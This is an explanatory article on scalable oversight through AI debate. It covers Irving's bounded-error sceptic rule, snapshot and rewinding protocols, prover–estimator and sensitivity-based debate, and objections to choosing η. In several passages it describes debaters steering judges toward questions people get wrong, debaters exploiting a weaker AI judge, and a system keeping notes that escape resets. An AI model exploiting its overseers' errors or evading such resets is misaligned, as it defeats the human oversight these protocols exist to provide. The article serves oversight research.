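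Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human error in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers, though the results may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, they could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

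### A sceptic who may overrule the human

Irving's post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, turns this suggestion into a rule. It assumes that the human oracle is wrong on at most a fraction η of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. This fraction is measured over a distribution μ of questions, which corresponds to the clean distribution.

One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction η of μ. Whenever the human answers a question from this set, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

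If the human's errors make up no more than η of μ and Bob knows where they are, he can choose exactly those questions and supply the right answers. The debate then proceeds as it would with an infallible human, so Alice can't win with a false claim.

When Alice's claim is true, Bob still tries to win by choosing the set that most damages Alice's argument. Alice therefore wins only if the argument still works after losing any set of weight η. Alice may adapt to Bob's choice, so if two separate arguments each prove the claim and Bob can block only one, Alice can use the other.

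Under this rule, then, human error can make true claims lose. Balcan and colleagues' abstaining learners similarly give up some correct answers, since they answer only when no permitted corruption could have made the answer wrong. But rejecting a true claim isn't always safe. A developer can avoid using the code if Bob defeats the claim "this code is secure", but may use it if he defeats the claim "this code contains a backdoor".

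### One crucial question or many

Suppose η is 1%. Alice could rest the whole argument on one human answer, or on a majority of 1,000 answers:

| Alice's argument | Share of each question in μ | Share Bob must overwrite to break the argument | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crucial answer | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | Bob |
| Majority of 1,000, with 550 in favour | 0.01% | 0.5% | Bob |
| Majority of 1,000, with 900 in favour | 0.01% | 4% | Alice |
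| Majority of 1,000, with 900 in favour | 0.0001% | 0.04% | Bob |

With 900 answers in favour, Bob has to reverse 400 to remove the majority. Whether he can do this depends on how common the questions are. In the last row, all 1,000 questions together make up only 0.1% of μ, so Bob could overwrite every one. An argument therefore needs both a wide margin and questions that cover a substantial part of the distribution.

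### Which questions does η count?

Irving distinguishes two choices of μ. The *natural* distribution consists of questions that people normally receive. The *induced* distribution consists of the questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well.

People's error rate on natural questions can differ greatly from their error rate on the questions they answer in debates. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions, all of one kind, and trained debaters steer half of their debates towards that kind. People are then wrong on half the questions they answer. Policies exploit errors in a reward model in much the same way.

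If η refers to natural questions, Bob's allowance may cover nearly everything the debaters ask, so he could overwrite almost any answer and leave the human with little influence on the result. If η refers to induced questions, the allowance does limit Bob, but it requires a much stronger assumption, that people are right on nearly all the questions debaters choose in order to win.

A developer can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, while the natural distribution may be unknown. But observing the questions doesn't show how often people answer them correctly, and the questions change whenever training changes the debaters.

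Experiments suggest that the steering is a real danger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI judge supervised a stronger model. The paper concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words per debater prevented this, but they can leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

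### A saved copy of Bob

Bob can't write down the chosen set, because it is far too large. Even if questions were only 100 bits long, a complete list would need a verdict on each of about 10³⁰ questions. Irving's solution comes from *cross-examination*, a version of debate that uses saved copies of a debater to catch inconsistencies:

1. The debate starts with a question, and the developer saves a copy of Bob's current state, called Cliff.
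2. The developer draws questions from μ and asks Cliff whether to reject the human's answer to each. After every question, the developer restores Cliff to the saved state.
3. If Cliff rejects too many, Bob has broken the rule. Otherwise Alice and Bob begin to argue.
4. When the argument reaches a question for the human, the developer asks Cliff about it. If Cliff rejects it, Bob supplies the answer.

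The developer can check how often Cliff rejects questions without any human labels. Suppose the limit is 1% and the developer gives Cliff 10,000 questions. A copy that rejects 0.5% of questions will reject about 50, give or take 7, while one that rejects 1% will reject about 100, give or take 10. A cutoff of 75 separates them well. But the developer must draw the questions from μ, which is difficult if μ is the natural distribution and nobody knows it exactly.

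Restoring Cliff each time prevents the copy from counting its rejections or changing its standards during the debate. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the same kind of reset to question a single AI system without a second debater. They warn that their guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere the developer doesn't also reset. The method is hard to test with people as debaters because, as UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda points out, nobody can fully save and restore a person's mental state.

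Irving leaves several problems open. Cliff has to work out in advance which human answers to distrust, which could be very hard. Bob might instead build up the set of distrusted answers as the argument proceeds, but different branches can lead to the same question. Suppose Bob lets each of two branches reject up to 0.5% of μ, and both depend on a kind of question that makes up 0.8% of μ. Neither branch can reject these questions, although rejecting them once would serve both branches and stay within the total allowance of 1%.

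The basic result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If their power is limited, the rule can only cover sets of errors that have a reasonably short description. Irving suspects that something useful will still hold, but he isn't confident.

### Can anyone choose η?

The researcher Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure η without knowing the correct answers. Irving first suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams, but this works only if the developer knows μ. The comparison can reveal mistakes people make because they are rushed or lack knowledge, but not mistakes the larger team also makes.

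Irving's other suggestion was that the developer raise η until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing", but it gives as much protection as the task allows, and the developer can see how many claims survive without knowing which are true. However, the resulting η depends on how robust the arguments are and doesn't show how often people are wrong. If useful work is possible only up to η = 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the procedure settles near 2% and the guarantee doesn't apply. The developer could say at most that the system is safe if people err on no more than 2% of questions.

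Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. An error rate measured on rested judges and neutrally worded questions could therefore be lower than the rate in a real debate.

### The halting-problem analogy

Wei Dai's second objection is that debate may make little use of the human's answers, even when they are all correct. The *halting problem* asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. Suppose we replace the human with an oracle that always solves it correctly, and let μ be uniform over all programs. The debate is about whether one program, T, halts. The answers that bear on T are a tiny fraction of μ, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice can then win only by proving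 the answer without the oracle's help.

The analogy assumes that Bob chooses the set after seeing the question, and Wei Dai asked whether this assumption is right. It is in the snapshot protocol, because the question comes before the copy. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set η.

The objection seems correct for the protocol as written. Any research project depends on a small part of all the questions people could receive, so Bob can usually block everything relevant to it. The analogy is weaker if μ contains only questions about that project, but then η has to limit human error within that narrow subject.

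Making Bob choose before the question is known would help more. People's standing errors don't depend on the debate's topic, so a Bob who knew all of them could still block them, but a Bob who wanted to defeat a true claim could no longer target it. Ordinary poisoning is weaker than instance-targeted poisoning for the same reason. If an honest argument needs 20 human answers, each to a question distributed like μ, and η = 0.1%, Bob could spoil at most 2% of such arguments on average. But Cliff would have to anticipate human errors on every subject at once, which worsens the difficulty Irving describes.

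### Rejecting delicate arguments

Later work limits how much an argument may depend on any small part of itself, mainly because of *obfuscated arguments* rather than human error. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said these arguments came up in experiments where people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could present a long, plausible argument and challenge the opponent to point to the mistake. The honest debater knew there probably was one but couldn't find it.

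In *prover–estimator debate*, Alice breaks a claim into parts and Bob gives each part a probability of being true. To win, Alice must show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If the claim has a flaw that neither debater can find, Bob wins. Suppose a claim needs all of its 100 parts to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If one part is false and Alice can't tell which, she can't show that any of the probabilities is unreasonable. But if all 100 are true, she can show only that each probability is one percentage point too low, which isn't enough to win. Arguments that need every one of many parts to be true therefore lose even when they are correct.

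Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on its conclusion. A true claim needs a stable argument to win, but an honest Bob can defeat false claims on average even without stability. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one at random and has about a 26% chance of finding a lie. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the result, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding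 it. The protocol lets Bob win immediately by showing that the argument is this sensitive.

The debate then moves to the paper that Bob picked. Bob has at least a one in four chance at each of three levels, and so at least a one in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. About 300 debates give a 99% chance of catching it, while a full examination takes nearly a million answers. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask the human questions and can't examine how the human reaches an answer.

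These theorems define the human's answer as correct, but we can work out what the sensitivity limit implies when the human makes errors. With three levels and the same limit, human errors can overturn a true claim in a full examination only if they affect at least one in 64 of the final questions, weighted by how often Bob would pick them. That fraction is measured over the argument's own questions, so the halting-problem objection doesn't apply.

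To defend a false claim, however, Alice has to lie on at least one in 64 of the final questions, and she wins every time if people believe all of those lies. She chooses how to break up the claim, so those may be the questions that people get wrong.

### Fixed computations and fallible checks

A developer can reduce this steering by fixing the procedure in advance. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider a fixed computation that uses a human's answers to many questions and gives the same result if any small fraction η of those answers changes. A single AI system reports the result and the answers used to compute it. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction η of the answers must be wrong, so checking on the order of 1/η answers will probably reveal an error.

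Guan and colleagues made this faster by rewinding the system. In their test, an image classifier stood in for the human, and the checker typically needed about 76 of the classifier's answers to verify computations that used as many as 67 million.

If people are wrong on fewer than η of the questions in such a computation, the result is the same as with perfect answers. Chen and colleagues suggest achieving this by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, but neither helps much with errors that people share. Some tasks can't be robust. In one of the paper's examples, every passage of a legal contract must be correct, so a single bad passage out of 500 should change the verdict. Fixing the procedure also doesn't remove all of the steering, because the AI system still writes the contract and may word it to mislead.

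*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for mistakes in the checking itself. In its example, a person checks a conference schedule against one randomly chosen requirement at a time, rejecting it at the first failed check and accepting it after enough passes.

Suppose there are 20 requirements and a bad schedule breaks one of them. If the person makes a mistake in at most 2% of checks, a bad schedule passes each check with a probability of at most 97%, so it takes 99 checks to reduce its chance of acceptance below 5%. But a good schedule must also pass all 99 checks despite the person's mistakes, and its guaranteed chance of acceptance falls to about 14%. If the person errs in only 0.1% of checks, 60 checks are enough and a good schedule is accepted at least 94% of the time.

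This guarantee holds whatever the AI system says, but only if the limit on human error also holds after every possible conversation, which amounts to requiring a low error rate on induced questions. That may be reasonable for a schedule, since comparing two entries is easy however the system behaves. Nobody has established such a limit for judgements about safety research. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* research agenda still lists as an open problem how to let the estimator in prover–estimator debate block questions that exploit systematic human bias.
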